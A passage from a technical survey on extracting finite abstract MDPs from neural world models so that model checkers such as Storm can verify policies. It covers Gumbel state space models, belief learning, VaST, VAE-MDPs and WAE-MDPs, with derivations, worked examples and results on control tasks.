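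Hudák and colleagues propose the Gumbel state space model, which makes the memory discrete from the start. It borrows the idea of discrete memory from *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extracts policies with finite memory from neural networks. An encoder turns each observation into a small categorical code. A second network takes a code, a memory value and an action, and returns a probability distribution over the next code and the next memory value. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax formula for both the code and the memory. A decoder predicts the next observation from the code, and other networks predict rewards and whether the episode continues.

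Extracting the finite model is then simple. A program lists every pair of code and memory value, runs the dynamics network on each pair and action to get the distribution over next pairs, and writes the results into a table. It also uses the other networks to get each pair's reward and whether the pair is terminal. Storm can then read the table.

This works only if both sets are small. With 256 codes, 16 memory values and two actions, there are 4,096 states and up to 34 million transition probabilities. With 256 memory values instead of 16, there are up to 8.6 billion transition probabilities.

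### Results of the preliminary experiments

Hudák and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, and their experiments focus on fully observable environments. In the first, the model had to reproduce images of single handwritten digits, then the sequence from 0 to 9, and then the results of three actions that increased a digit by one, decreased it by one or left it unchanged. Some transitions were deliberately wrong; for example, 10% of increases gave the result of a decrease. The model had 256 possible codes and no memory.

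It handled all three tasks, although ten states would have been enough. About ten codes decoded to clear digits, and the rest decoded to blurry digits or mixtures of several. A smaller code space made the digits harder to represent, and a larger one contained more codes with no clear meaning.

The second group of experiments tested a full planning loop. The program collects runs with random actions, trains the model, extracts an MDP and has Storm compute a policy. It then collects more data with that policy and repeats the process. The test environments were CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and simulators of finite models written in PRISM's language. Storm's policies were competitive with those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the learned MDP was imprecise.

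But the training was unstable. Storm returns deterministic policies, which may never try the actions that would reveal errors in the model. Adding random actions helped only somewhat. In both kinds of environment, the encoder also tended to map everything to a few codes, which made the next code easy to predict but lost information. On the PRISM models, if the encoder used only a few relevant codes at the start, it did not learn to use more later. Hudák and colleagues think that tuning each part of the loss function might reduce the problem, but they want a method that does not need such tuning.

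Two other failures matter more for verification. The dynamics network's predicted codes did not match the encoder's codes well enough, so imagined runs drifted from the correct ones. Decoding each prediction into an observation and encoding it again fixed this, but the table for Storm comes directly from the dynamics network, without that correction. The model also learned rewards and final states poorly because they are rare. In a safety analysis, a collision is typically a rare final state, so missing some collisions would make the computed risk too low.

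The experiments therefore show that a model checker can find useful policies in a model of this kind. They provide little evidence that the model's failure probabilities are accurate, or that discrete memory works when the environment is partly hidden. For the PRISM simulators, Storm could test accuracy directly by computing the same probability in the original model and the learned one.

Hudák and colleagues also suggest an alternative that omits the dynamics network. An autoencoder would turn observations into discrete codes, and IOALERGIA, the algorithm that CASTLE uses, would learn the transitions from sequences of those codes.

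### When the extracted model is partially observable

The Gumbel model's table has a state for each pair of code and memory value, but an agent in the real environment receives only the code from its encoder. In DreamerV2, an agent can calculate the memory from its past observations and actions, but the Gumbel model's network draws the next memory value at random, so the agent may not be able to work it out from its history. Hudák and colleagues therefore call the extracted object a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent's observations may not reveal the state.

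Treating a POMDP as an ordinary MDP can make a policy look better than any real policy could be. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the memory value is A or B with equal probability. If the value is A, the left exit causes a fall with probability 0.2 and the right exit is safe. If it is B, the risks are swapped. A policy that could use the memory value could make the probability of falling as low as 0 or as high as 0.2. If the policy sees only the code, the robot falls with probability 0.1 whichever exit it takes. The MDP's maximum is still a valid upper limit on the risk, but a policy that sees only the code cannot achieve the MDP's minimum.

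An agent can use its history to work out which hidden states are likely. The resulting probability distribution is called a belief. Suppose a hidden value is equally likely to be A or B, and a warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if it is A and 0.4 if it is B. After the light comes on once, the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. If the value stays the same and the light comes on again, the probability of A rises to 0.8.

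Beliefs restore the Markov property, because the current belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. But beliefs are lists of real numbers, so even a finite POMDP has a continuous belief space. Making the world model's memory finite therefore leads back to a continuous state space, now one made up of beliefs.

Solving a POMDP is also much harder than solving an MDP. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Volk and colleagues show that Storm supports POMDPs, but tools like Storm have to approximate or restrict the policy's memory. Fixing a policy with finite memory makes the problem easy again, because it turns a finite POMDP into a finite Markov chain.

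A finite POMDP can also come from sources other than a neural network's codes. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) learns one from partially observed runs with help from a language model. Delgrange proposes having a language model write the world model as a PRISM program, which a model checker would test and the language model would then revise. This proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and the generated programs may be inconsistent.

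### Learning beliefs with the Wasserstein Believer

*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) first learns a latent model of the environment with a Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP, whose abstract states represent both the hidden state and the observation. Calculating the exact belief in this model would require adding up probabilities over all abstract states, which is too slow, so a separate network learns to approximate each belief update from the previous belief, the action and the new observation. The policy chooses its actions based on that network's representation of the belief.

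The method needs the true hidden state only during training. Avalos and colleagues argue that a simulator can provide it, for example from its working memory, and that a robot in a laboratory can carry extra sensors. Hudák and colleagues want to avoid this requirement. The requirement would be easy to meet if the original model were a trained world model, because a program can read the world model's memory at every step. The guarantees would then apply to the world model, not to the environment.

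Avalos and colleagues prove a bound on the average value gap over the histories that the policy produces. In slightly simplified notation, it is

gap ≤ [L_R + L′_R + R·L_B + γK(L_P + L′_P + L_B + L_O)] / (1 − γ), with K = R/(1 − γ).

L_R and L_P are the reward and transition losses, and R is the largest reward in the latent model. The belief loss L_B measures how far the learned beliefs are from the exact beliefs in the latent model, and L_O measures errors in predicted observations. L′_R and L′_P compare the rewards and transitions of the true abstract state with those of a state drawn from the belief. If all six losses are 0.001 and R is 1, the bound is 0.39 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 40 and the highest possible value is 100.

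L′_R and L′_P can stay large even if the network learns perfectly, and they weaken the bound most where the hidden state matters most. In the earlier example, two identical-looking corridors have fall probabilities of 0.2 and 0. If they are equally likely and otherwise lead to the same place, a state drawn from the correct belief puts the robot in the wrong corridor half the time, so L′_P is 0.1. If the robot faced this uncertainty at every step, L′_P alone would add 9 to the bound at γ = 0.9.

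Avalos and colleagues compared their method with a standard recurrent agent and with DVRL, another method that learns beliefs. In one task, the agent had to name the suit of a card it had seen eight steps earlier, and only their method learned to do so. In a cart-pole task with all velocities hidden, the recurrent agent learned faster, but their method eventually matched it. Their method also earned the highest reward in a version of Space Invaders that hid the aliens' direction of movement. It had some advantage in these comparisons because it used the hidden states during training. The experiments measured only rewards, and Avalos and colleagues leave the formal verification of policies under partial observability to future work.

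## How does a variational autoencoder learn a finite MDP?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. Training balances how well the decoder reconstructs the input from the code against how likely the code is under a second distribution, called the prior. Most VAEs use a fixed prior. To learn a finite MDP, one can replace the fixed prior with a learned transition function that predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and keep the codes short enough for a model checker to enumerate.

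### Variational state tabulation

Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018) used this idea for planning in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*. Their agent explored 3D mazes using first-person images. At most 0.3% of the images it saw were identical to one from an earlier episode, so a table with one row per image would have been useless.

Variational State Tabulation (VaST) encodes each image as a string of bits. A decoder reconstructs the image from the bits, and a transition network predicts the bits of the next image. The loss for each step is the reconstruction error plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the encoder's distribution to the transition network's prediction. Training relaxes the bits to continuous values so that gradients can pass through them.

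For planning, VaST rounds the encoder's outputs and counts transitions between the resulting codes, as in clustering. The planner does not use the transition network because that network works with relaxed bits, predicts each bit independently of the others and learns slowly. The encoder keeps changing during training, so VaST also corrects old counts. If a run went through codes A, B and C, and the encoder later assigns the middle image to D, VaST subtracts one from the counts for A → B and B → C and adds one to the counts for A → D and D → C.

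With 32 bits, VaST slightly outperformed the best competing method in a complex maze, and clearly outperformed every competing method once the maze contained hazards. It could also learn from a single experience. Corneil and colleagues added a teleporter that created a shortcut and led the agent through it once. About 20,000 steps later, the agent was using the teleporter regularly, while agents without the guided run found it in only two of five trials. VaST learned to play Pong, but had less success with other Atari games.

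These experiments measured reward. VaST has no safety labels and no bound on the difference between its table and the environment, so nobody could say how accurate a failure probability computed from the table would be.

### The parts of a VAE-MDP

Delgrange and colleagues designed the VAE-MDP for verification. They start with a policy already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, run it in an environment simulator (the original model), and train the following parts on the recorded transitions.

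| Part | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State encoder | Original state | Abstract state |
| Action encoder | Abstract state, original action | Abstract action |
| Transition function | Abstract state, abstract action | Probabilities of next abstract states |
| Reward model | Abstract state, abstract action | Reward |
| State decoder | Abstract state | Original state |
| Action decoder | Abstract state, abstract action | Original action |
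| Latent policy | Abstract state | Probabilities of abstract actions |

The transition function and reward model define the latent MDP. The latent policy is distilled from the original policy, which it learns to imitate while seeing only abstract states. Running the latent policy in the simulator also requires the state encoder and the action decoder. If the original actions are already discrete, the latent MDP keeps them, and the action encoder and decoder are unnecessary.

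During training, the encoders and decoders output probability distributions. After training, the program uses only the most likely output of each distribution, so the state encoder becomes the deterministic embedding function φ. The state decoder is no longer needed, but a person can use it to see what kind of original state each abstract state represents.

### Deriving the training objective

The model should give high probability to the traces that the original policy produces. A trace τ is a sequence of states, actions, rewards and labels. Let z be a sequence of abstract states that could lie behind it. The probability of the trace is

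P(τ) = Σ_z P(τ | z) P̄(z),

where P̄(z) is the probability that the latent MDP produces z under the latent policy, and P(τ | z) is the probability that the decoders and the reward model then produce τ. (With continuous actions, z includes the abstract actions too.) This sum is far too long to compute. With 512 abstract states and 200 steps, it has more than 10^500 terms.

The encoder makes the problem manageable by proposing likely sequences. Let Q(z | τ) be its distribution. By Bayes' rule, P(τ) = P(τ | z) P̄(z) / P(z | τ) for every possible z. Taking logarithms, averaging over Q, and adding and subtracting log Q gives

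log P(τ) = E_Q[log P(τ | z)] − KL(Q(· | τ) ‖ P̄) + KL(Q(· | τ) ‖ P(· | τ)).

The last term contains the intractable distribution P(z | τ), but it is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower bound on log P(τ), called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Raising the ELBO makes the trace more likely or brings the encoder closer to the true distribution over abstract sequences.

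Delgrange and colleagues assume that the process is ergodic, so an average over long traces becomes an average over single transitions from the stationary distribution. The ELBO per step is then −(D + R), where D is the distortion and R is the rate. For discrete actions,

D = −E[log P(s′ | z′) + log π̄(a | z) + log P(r | z, a)],

R = E[KL(φ(· | s′) ‖ P̄(· | z))].

A transition leads from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, and z and z′ are now the abstract states of s and s′. P̄(· | z) is the transition function averaged over the actions of the latent policy π̄. For continuous actions, the distortion measures how well the action decoder recovers a, the rate uses the transition function for the chosen abstract action, and a second KL term trains the latent policy to match the action encoder.

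The first of the distortion's three parts favours codes that identify the original state precisely. The second trains the latent policy to copy the original one and discourages merging states where the original policy acts differently. The third discourages merging states with different rewards.

Minimizing the rate makes the next abstract state easier to predict. If the encoder is deterministic, the rate is the average of −ln P̄(z′ | z), where P̄(z′ | z) is the probability that the model gave to the code that came next. For the fast robot, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for crossing, docked and collided, an exact transition function has a rate of 0.80. The flawed one used earlier, (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), has a rate of about 0.83. Minimizing the rate therefore favors correct probabilities, but an encoder that mapped all three situations to one code would reduce it to zero.

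### Label bits

To avoid merging states with different labels, Delgrange and colleagues reserve one bit of the abstract state for each label. The program copies the original state's labels into these bits, and the encoder network produces only the rest, so states with different labels get different abstract states whatever the network learns. The decoder can also read the labels directly from the abstract state, so the training objective needs no term for label errors.

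In CartPole, one bit records whether the cart's position is safe and another whether the pole's angle is safe. The encoder can use the other seven of its nine bits to divide the states that share the same labels into at most 128 abstract states. Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that must swing upwards, has seven label bits out of 13. Six of them record the signs of velocities and the ranges of angles, so they act partly as hand-chosen features.

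A trained world model may need a classifier to supply the labels, as with labelled clusters. The encoder can still merge safe states that have very different futures.

### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse happens when a VAE learns not to use its codes. In a VAE-MDP, the encoder then maps every input to one or a few abstract states. Label bits do little to prevent this, since the encoder can still merge all states that share the same labels.

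The ELBO does not reliably prevent this. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows that a sufficiently flexible model can reach the same ELBO with a high rate and low distortion or with zero rate and high distortion. The paper demonstrates this on artificial data with a hidden variable that took one of two values, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The data carried 0.5 nats of information about this variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data's distribution, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. When the same model was trained to keep its rate at 0.5 nats, its codes formed two clusters that matched the two values.

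The VAE-MDP's decoders are much simpler than this, but Delgrange and colleagues still saw collapse after a few training steps. This is probably because predictable codes lower the rate immediately, while an untrained decoder gains little from informative codes.

Their first remedy changes the weights in the objective to

−(D + βR) + αH,

where H is the entropy of the code frequencies over all visited states, which is high when the encoder uses many codes evenly. They start with β = 0 and, for example, α = 10. The rate then has no influence, and the encoder has a strong incentive to spread states over the available codes. After 10,000 steps, α shrinks towards 0 and β grows towards 1, which gradually restores the ELBO. If the two weights change by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁵ per step, α is about 3.7 and β about 0.63 after another 100,000 steps. Until the weights reach their final values, the objective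 is no longer a lower bound on the log-probability of the traces.

The second remedy changes which transitions the network trains on. The program stores up to a million transitions in a replay buffer and samples some more often than others. With bucket-based priority, a transition whose code has appeared b times in N steps gets priority N/b. After 10,000 steps, a code that appeared ten times has priority 1,000, and one that appeared 5,000 times has priority 2. The program dampens this difference by raising priorities to a power of about 1/3, so it samples a transition with the rarer code about eight times as often as one with the more common code. With loss-based priority, the program more often samples transitions that the current model represents badly.

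With uniform sampling, CartPole's latent space collapsed to two abstract states. Bucket-based sampling kept many more in use. It also gives rare situations more weight than k-means does, which is useful for safety analysis. But if the encoder has merged a rare dangerous state into a common code, bucket-based sampling gives that state no extra weight. Loss-based sampling may still select it more often if the decoder reconstructs it poorly.

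These remedies make training laborious. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange and colleagues write that most of VAE-MDP training goes into handling collapse and preparing for the second phase, when abstraction and distillation take place. The weights, their schedules and the type of replay buffer all need tuning, and the best settings differed between environments.

### Distilling the policy and counting transitions

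An imperfect copy of a policy can reach states that the original never visits, and the training data don't cover those states. To reduce this problem, Delgrange and colleagues train the original policy from random starting states, so that it behaves well in more situations. They also let the latent policy choose some of the actions during data collection, starting with half and decreasing to none. They used both methods in Acrobot and Pendulum.

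Like VaST's network, the learned transition function is flawed because it predicts each bit independently. Delgrange and colleagues later illustrated this with a state that leads to code 100 with probability 1/2 and to 010 and 011 with probability 1/4 each. The best independent probabilities that the three bits are 1 are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which give code 100 a probability of only 3/16. The first bit means "goal" and the second "unsafe", and the model also gives a probability of 3/16 to code 110, a state that is both and never occurs.

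To avoid such errors, Delgrange and colleagues discard the learned transition probabilities after training. They then simulate the environment for 200,000 steps, encode the states and count the transitions, as in clustering. VAE training therefore mainly determines which states belong together and learns a policy for them. Sparse data is also a problem here, as it is in clustering. CartPole's latent MDP has at most 1,024 pairs of abstract state and action, or about 195 steps per pair, but the largest latent MDP tested has 327,680 possible pairs. The policy visits only some of these, but many of those it visits will have few observations.

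### Experiments on five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard simulated tasks. They chose latent spaces small enough for existing model checkers.

| Task | Numbers in the original state | Bits in the abstract state | Label bits | Possible abstract states | Actions in the latent MDP | Replay priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 4 | 9 | 2 | 512 | Original | Bucket |
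| MountainCar | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1,024 | Original | Bucket |
| Acrobot | 6 | 13 | 7 | 8,192 | Original | Bucket |
| Pendulum | 3 | 13 | 4 | 8,192 | 3 learned | Loss |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16 | 6 | 65,536 | 5 learned | Loss |

For each task, five models were trained with different random seeds, and the latent policy was regularly run in the simulator for 30 episodes. In all five tasks, it eventually earned about as much reward as the original policy. So a few bits to encode the state and, in two tasks, a handful of actions were enough for good control.

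The reward loss stayed low, but the measured transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models, on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are large given that the bounds on the value gap multiply the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ). Part of the loss is unavoidable, because each abstract state covers many original states that lead to different places.

Another part comes from how the loss is measured. Estimating the transition loss exactly would require many samples from each original state, so the researchers instead estimate an upper bound, the average of 1 − P̄(z′ | z, a) over observed transitions. For the fast robot, a latent MDP with exactly the right probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a true loss of zero, but the upper bound is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. The measured values therefore don't show how inaccurate the latent MDPs were.

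The experiments measured rewards and losses but did not compare failure probabilities in the latent MDP with failure frequencies in the simulator. The inputs were also short lists of physical quantities, such as positions and speeds, which were much simpler than the latent vectors of many world models.

### KL divergence as a proxy for the transition loss

The bounds on the value gap use the transition loss, which measures Wasserstein distance, but VAE-MDP training minimizes a KL divergence. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that a better ELBO does not necessarily give the theoretical guarantees of abstraction quality. However, they report that KL divergence worked well as a proxy in their experiments, where the measured losses fell as the ELBO improved. They also note that Pinsker's inequality connects the two quantities.

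For any two distributions, Pinsker's inequality states that

total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2).

Wasserstein and total variation distance are equal in these finite latent MDPs, so by Pinsker's inequality a small KL divergence guarantees a small transition loss. For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the distance to 0.1. The inequality gives no useful limit once the divergence reaches 2, because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

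Pinsker's inequality is also weak for the divergence that the VAE-MDP minimizes, which compares the transition function with the single next state that occurred. For the fast robot, the exact transition function has a rate of 0.80, so the inequality only guarantees a loss of at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63, even though the loss is zero. Training minimizes the sum of distortion and rate, so the rate can rise even as the sum falls. The ELBO also averages over the states that the original policy visits, but the guarantee requires an average over the states that the latent policy visits.

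The bounds apply to any latent MDP that meets their assumptions, however it was obtained, so a loss measured after training can still give a valid bound for a model trained on a poor proxy. But training on such a proxy may produce a model whose bound is too loose to be useful.

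## What changes when the objective is optimal transport?

VAE-MDP training minimizes a KL divergence, but the bounds on the value gap use the transition loss L_P and the reward loss L_R. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange and colleagues put both losses into the training objective. Their method, the WAE-MDP, still distills a trained policy using data from an environment simulator, and it keeps the reserved label bits. The objective, the training algorithm and the transition function are new.

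### From optimal transport to a training objective

Optimal transport moves probability from one distribution to another over the smallest possible average distance, and that minimum is the Wasserstein distance. Here both distributions are over transitions. Running the original policy in the simulator gives real transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Running the latent policy in the latent MDP and decoding the results gives generated transitions of the same form. The distance between two transitions is the sum of the distances between their states, actions, rewards and next states. Training is meant to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real and generated transitions.

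Computing the Wasserstein distance directly would mean searching for the pairing of real and generated transitions with the smallest average distance between them. A theorem about autoencoders with deterministic decoders makes this search unnecessary, because an encoder already pairs each real transition with the one decoded from its code. The Wasserstein distance is then the lowest average reconstruction error among encoders whose codes have the same distribution as the latent MDP's transitions.

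Training replaces that last condition with a penalty of weight β. The penalty involves three distributions over latent transitions:

- Encoded transitions start and end at the codes of real states: (φ(s), a, φ(s′)).
- Mixed transitions start at the code of a real state, with the original policy's action, but the latent MDP draws the next code.
- Latent transitions come from the latent policy running in the latent MDP, without any real states.

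The penalty should measure how far the encoded transitions are from the latent ones. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the distance from encoded to mixed plus the distance from mixed to latent. Encoded and mixed transitions differ only in the next code, so the distance between them is at most L_P. Delgrange and colleagues call the distance from mixed to latent the steady-state regularizer, written W_ξ here. The networks are trained to minimize

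E[d(s, ŝ) + d(a, â) + d(s′, ŝ′)] + L_R + β(L_P + W_ξ),

where a hat marks a decoder's reconstruction. If the original actions are discrete, the action term disappears. If they are continuous, the latent transitions contain abstract actions instead.

The reconstruction error discourages the encoder from merging states that are far apart in the simulator's coordinates. It does not appear in the bounds on the value gap, and it can use up codes on coordinates that do not affect the future. L_R discourages merging states with different rewards, and L_P trains the transition function. Random dynamics no longer add to the loss by themselves. For the fast robot, the exact transition function has an L_P of zero, whereas its rate in the VAE-MDP objective was 0.80.

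As in the VAE-MDP, the averages cover the states the original policy visits, not those the latent policy visits. Delgrange and colleagues prove that if the latent policy generates the training transitions, the objective contains exactly the losses L_R and L_P that appear in the bounds. During distillation, the original policy generates the transitions, so the losses in the objective match those in the bounds only to the extent that the latent policy imitates the original policy well.

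### Why the objective needs a steady-state term

Without W_ξ, training could produce an accurate transition function but no policy that a model checker could use. The original policy needs the full original state to choose an action, and an abstract state doesn't contain it. The original policy could therefore act in the latent MDP only if a simulator ran alongside and supplied the original states.

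The latent policy needs only the abstract state to choose an action. W_ξ is the only term that trains it, because every action in the other terms comes from the original policy. Suppose the original policy always brakes in one abstract state, never brakes in another, and visits both equally often. A latent policy that brakes half the time in each state would brake just as often overall, but W_ξ would be large because the original policy never produces half of the latent policy's state-action pairs.

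If L_P and W_ξ both reached zero, running the latent policy in the latent MDP alone would produce the same long-run distribution of transitions as running the original policy in the simulator and encoding the transitions with φ. In practice neither reaches zero, and β sets their weight relative to the reconstruction and reward errors.

### Estimating the distances with critics

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q has a second formula:

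W(P, Q) = max_f (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]),

where f ranges over functions with slope at most 1, meaning that f never changes by more than the distance between two points. For the fast robot, the original model's distribution was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the flawed latent MDP's was (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). With every pair of states at distance 1, a best choice of f is 1 for "collided" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, the correct distance. A worse choice, with 0.4 for "collided", gives only 0.02. Without the limit on the slope, f could be 100 for "collided" and the formula would give 5, which means nothing.

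In a WAE-MDP, neural networks called critics serve as f. One critic estimates W_ξ by comparing mixed and latent transitions. A second estimates L_P by comparing encoded and mixed transitions. It also receives the original state and action, because the best f can differ for each original state.

A gradient penalty limits a critic's slope by adding a term to its loss that grows as the norm of its gradient moves away from 1. This is a soft constraint, so the distance estimates can err in both directions. They are too low if the critic has not found the best function, and they can be too high if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere.

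Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of transitions that the original policy produced in the simulator.
2. Encode the states, and the actions if they are continuous, to get encoded transitions.
3. Let the latent MDP draw a next code from each encoded start, to get mixed transitions.
4. Draw starting codes from a learned model of the latent stationary distribution, and let the latent policy and the transition function complete them, to get latent transitions.
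5. Adjust both critics to increase the differences they measure, minus the gradient penalty.
6. Every few rounds, adjust all the other networks to reduce the objective, using the critics' estimates for L_P and W_ξ.

Gradients also have to pass through the discrete codes. For each bit that does not hold a label, the state encoder outputs a number x, and the bit is 1 if x is positive. During training, σ(2x/λ) replaces this threshold, where σ is the sigmoid and λ is the temperature. The state encoder is deterministic, unlike the VAE-MDP's. The transition function and the latent policy still require sampling, which uses the same relaxed bits and Gumbel-softmax formula as before. For deployment and model checking, the program rounds everything to discrete codes.

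### What goes wrong when bits are independent

Delgrange and colleagues argue against independent bits with an example of a four-state Markov chain that moves from the initial state 000 to one of three other codes and then stays there. The table compares the true probabilities with the best approximation possible with independent bits.

| Next code | Meaning | True probability | With independent bits |
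| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | Initial state | 0 | 3/16 |
| 100 | Goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 010 | Unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011 | Unsafe | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 110, 111, 101, 001 | Not states of the chain | 0 | 3/8 in total |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is 9/16. More than a third of the probability goes to codes that represent no state, including two that are both "goal" and "unsafe". The data contain no transitions from these codes, so the transition network's output for them is arbitrary.

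Each label looks right by itself. The next state is unsafe with probability 1/2 in both columns, so a test that checked one label at a time for one step would not detect the error. The error appears over longer runs. In the true chain, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is 1/2. The model with independent bits assigns probability 1/4 to codes with neither label. If the process starts again from those codes, and codes with both labels count as unsafe, the probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state satisfies p = 1/2 + p/4, which gives p = 2/3.

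### Predicting the bits in order

The WAE-MDP's transition function is autoregressive, which means that it predicts each bit from the bits before it as well as from the current state and action:

P(b₁, …, b_n) = P(b₁) · P(b₂ | b₁) · … · P(b_n | b₁, …, b_{n−1}).

In principle, this form can represent any distribution over n bits. In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/2, and the second is always its opposite. The third is 0 after a goal, and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 1/2 for 100, 1/4 for 010, 1/4 for 011 and zero for everything else.

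A single network computes all these conditional probabilities. A mask removes the connections that would let the prediction for a bit depend on that bit or on later ones. Sampling must generate one bit at a time, so a 13-bit code takes 13 steps, but the network can compute the probability of a complete code in one pass.

For the VAE-MDP, transition probabilities counted in the simulator gave clearly better losses than the learned ones. The two gave generally similar losses for the WAE-MDP, so the WAE-MDP does not need the extra counting step, though counting can still be used as a check.

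### Why the codes did not collapse

Delgrange and colleagues observed no posterior collapse in WAE-MDP training. One reason is the learned model of the stationary distribution in step 4. It learns how often each combination of labels occurs, but it fixes each of the other bits to be 1 with probability 1/2, independently. W_ξ therefore pushes the encoder to use all codes with the same labels about equally often.

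CartPole's latent space has 128 codes for each combination of labels. If the encoder mapped all states with the same labels to a single code, the codes alone would contribute 127/128 to W_ξ, close to the maximum, with distinct codes at distance 1. Collapse still makes the next code easy to predict, so L_P still rewards it, but W_ξ now penalizes it. The VAE-MDP needed an extra entropy term and prioritized replay buffers to prevent collapse.

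The drawback of this pull is that a real policy rarely spends equal time in 128 situations, so an encoder pushed to even out the codes will divide common situations finely and group rare ones together, which is the opposite of what a safety analysis needs. The reconstruction and transition terms can counteract this, to a degree that depends on β. There is also no theorem that rules out collapse, only the observation that it did not occur in five tasks.

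### Results on the five control tasks

The tests used the same five tasks as the VAE-MDP tests, with five random seeds per task. The original policies came from standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN for discrete actions and SAC for continuous ones. Delgrange and colleagues report that the WAE-MDP distilled policies up to 10 times faster than the VAE-MDP. The WAE-MDP's latent policies approached the original policies' performance early in training on every task, while the VAE-MDP sometimes needed the whole training budget.

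The difference in model quality is smaller. When the two methods produced policies of similar performance, the WAE-MDP's measured losses were close to or lower than the VAE-MDP's. The comparison changed both the objective and the transition function, so the results do not show how much of the improvement is due to optimal transport. A VAE-MDP with autoregressive bits might have closed part of the gap.

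For verification, the team fixed the latent policy and used value iteration with γ = 0.99 to compute a failure property. They wrote their own value iteration program, which works with the neural network's version of the latent MDP. The largest latent MDP has 16,384 states and three actions, so a complete table would have about 805 million transition probabilities.

| Task | Training steps | Abstract states | Actions | L_R | Bound on L_P | Difference in reward value | Discounted failure value |
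| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 120,000 | 512 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 232,000 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 430,000 | 8,192 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 320,000 | 16,384 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 370,000 | 8,192 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

The second-to-last column compares the discounted reward that the latent policy earns from the initial state in the simulator with the value computed in the latent MDP. The theory assumes rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, so at γ = 0.99 values can range from −50 to 50. On that scale, even Pendulum's difference of 4.33 is moderate, and LunarLander's is tiny. The table has no such comparison for failures, so it does not show whether the values in the last column match what happens in the simulator.

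Each failure property concerns whether the agent fails before its episode ends, but the definition of failure depends on the task. In CartPole, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle. In MountainCar and Acrobot, it means running out of time before reaching the goal, in LunarLander, not landing safely, and in Pendulum, ending the episode outside a safe region. These properties use the "until" operator of the property language. For CartPole, the query in PRISM's notation would be `P=? [ !"reset" U "unsafe" ]`, the probability of reaching an unsafe state without a reset first, although PRISM's version is undiscounted.

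The discount makes the last column hard to read as a failure rate, especially where failure can come only at the end of an episode. A standard Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps, and 0.99²⁰⁰ is 0.13, so a policy that failed in every episode would get a value of only 0.13 in the simulator, and 0.035 would correspond to failure in about a quarter of episodes. This conversion is unreliable because the three numbers in a Pendulum state do not include the step count. The latent MDP therefore cannot count steps and can only end an episode with some probability at each one. If that probability were 1/200 everywhere, a policy that always failed would get 0.33, and 0.035 would mean about one failure in ten episodes. MountainCar's zero is easier to interpret. It means that practically no run in the latent MDP fails, although the bound of 0.38 on L_P does not rule out failures in the simulator.

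### Policies that are sensitive to noise

Delgrange and colleagues write that policies highly sensitive to noise, such as those in robotics simulations, are laborious to distill. A latent policy must choose its action the same way in all original states that share a code. If a walking robot's policy relies on tiny corrections that depend on exact joint angles, replacing those angles with a short code acts like noise, and the robot may fall.

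They argue that a failed distillation reveals that the original policy was not robust, and that a successful one can even remove some of its fragility, because the latent policy treats states with similar futures alike. This is plausible if the original network reacts to differences that don't matter. But some tasks require different actions in nearby states, and then distillation fails because the code is too short. A failed distillation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Retraining with more bits would help distinguish them, though each extra bit doubles the number of abstract states.

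The difficulty does not make the verification wrong, because a poorly distilled latent policy can still be checked in the latent MDP and run in the simulator. But the policy may perform too badly to use. This is a serious limit here, because many of the world models that people would like to verify predict the movements of robots.

### Do estimated distances make the abstraction inaccurate?

Hudák and colleagues object to the method's use of Wasserstein distances. The computation needed to find one exactly grows with the cube of the number of states, so complex models require estimates, which they say lead to inaccurate abstractions. They raise this objection when discussing related work and give no experiment to support it.

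For general distances between states, the computation needed for the Wasserstein distance grows with the cube of the number of states. With 16,384 states, that is about 4 × 10¹² operations for a single pair of distributions. But in these latent MDPs the Wasserstein distance can equal the total variation distance, which takes only one pass through the list of states. Delgrange and colleagues explained when they introduced the VAE-MDP that the harder problem is getting many next states from the same original state, because an ordinary run through an environment supplies only one.

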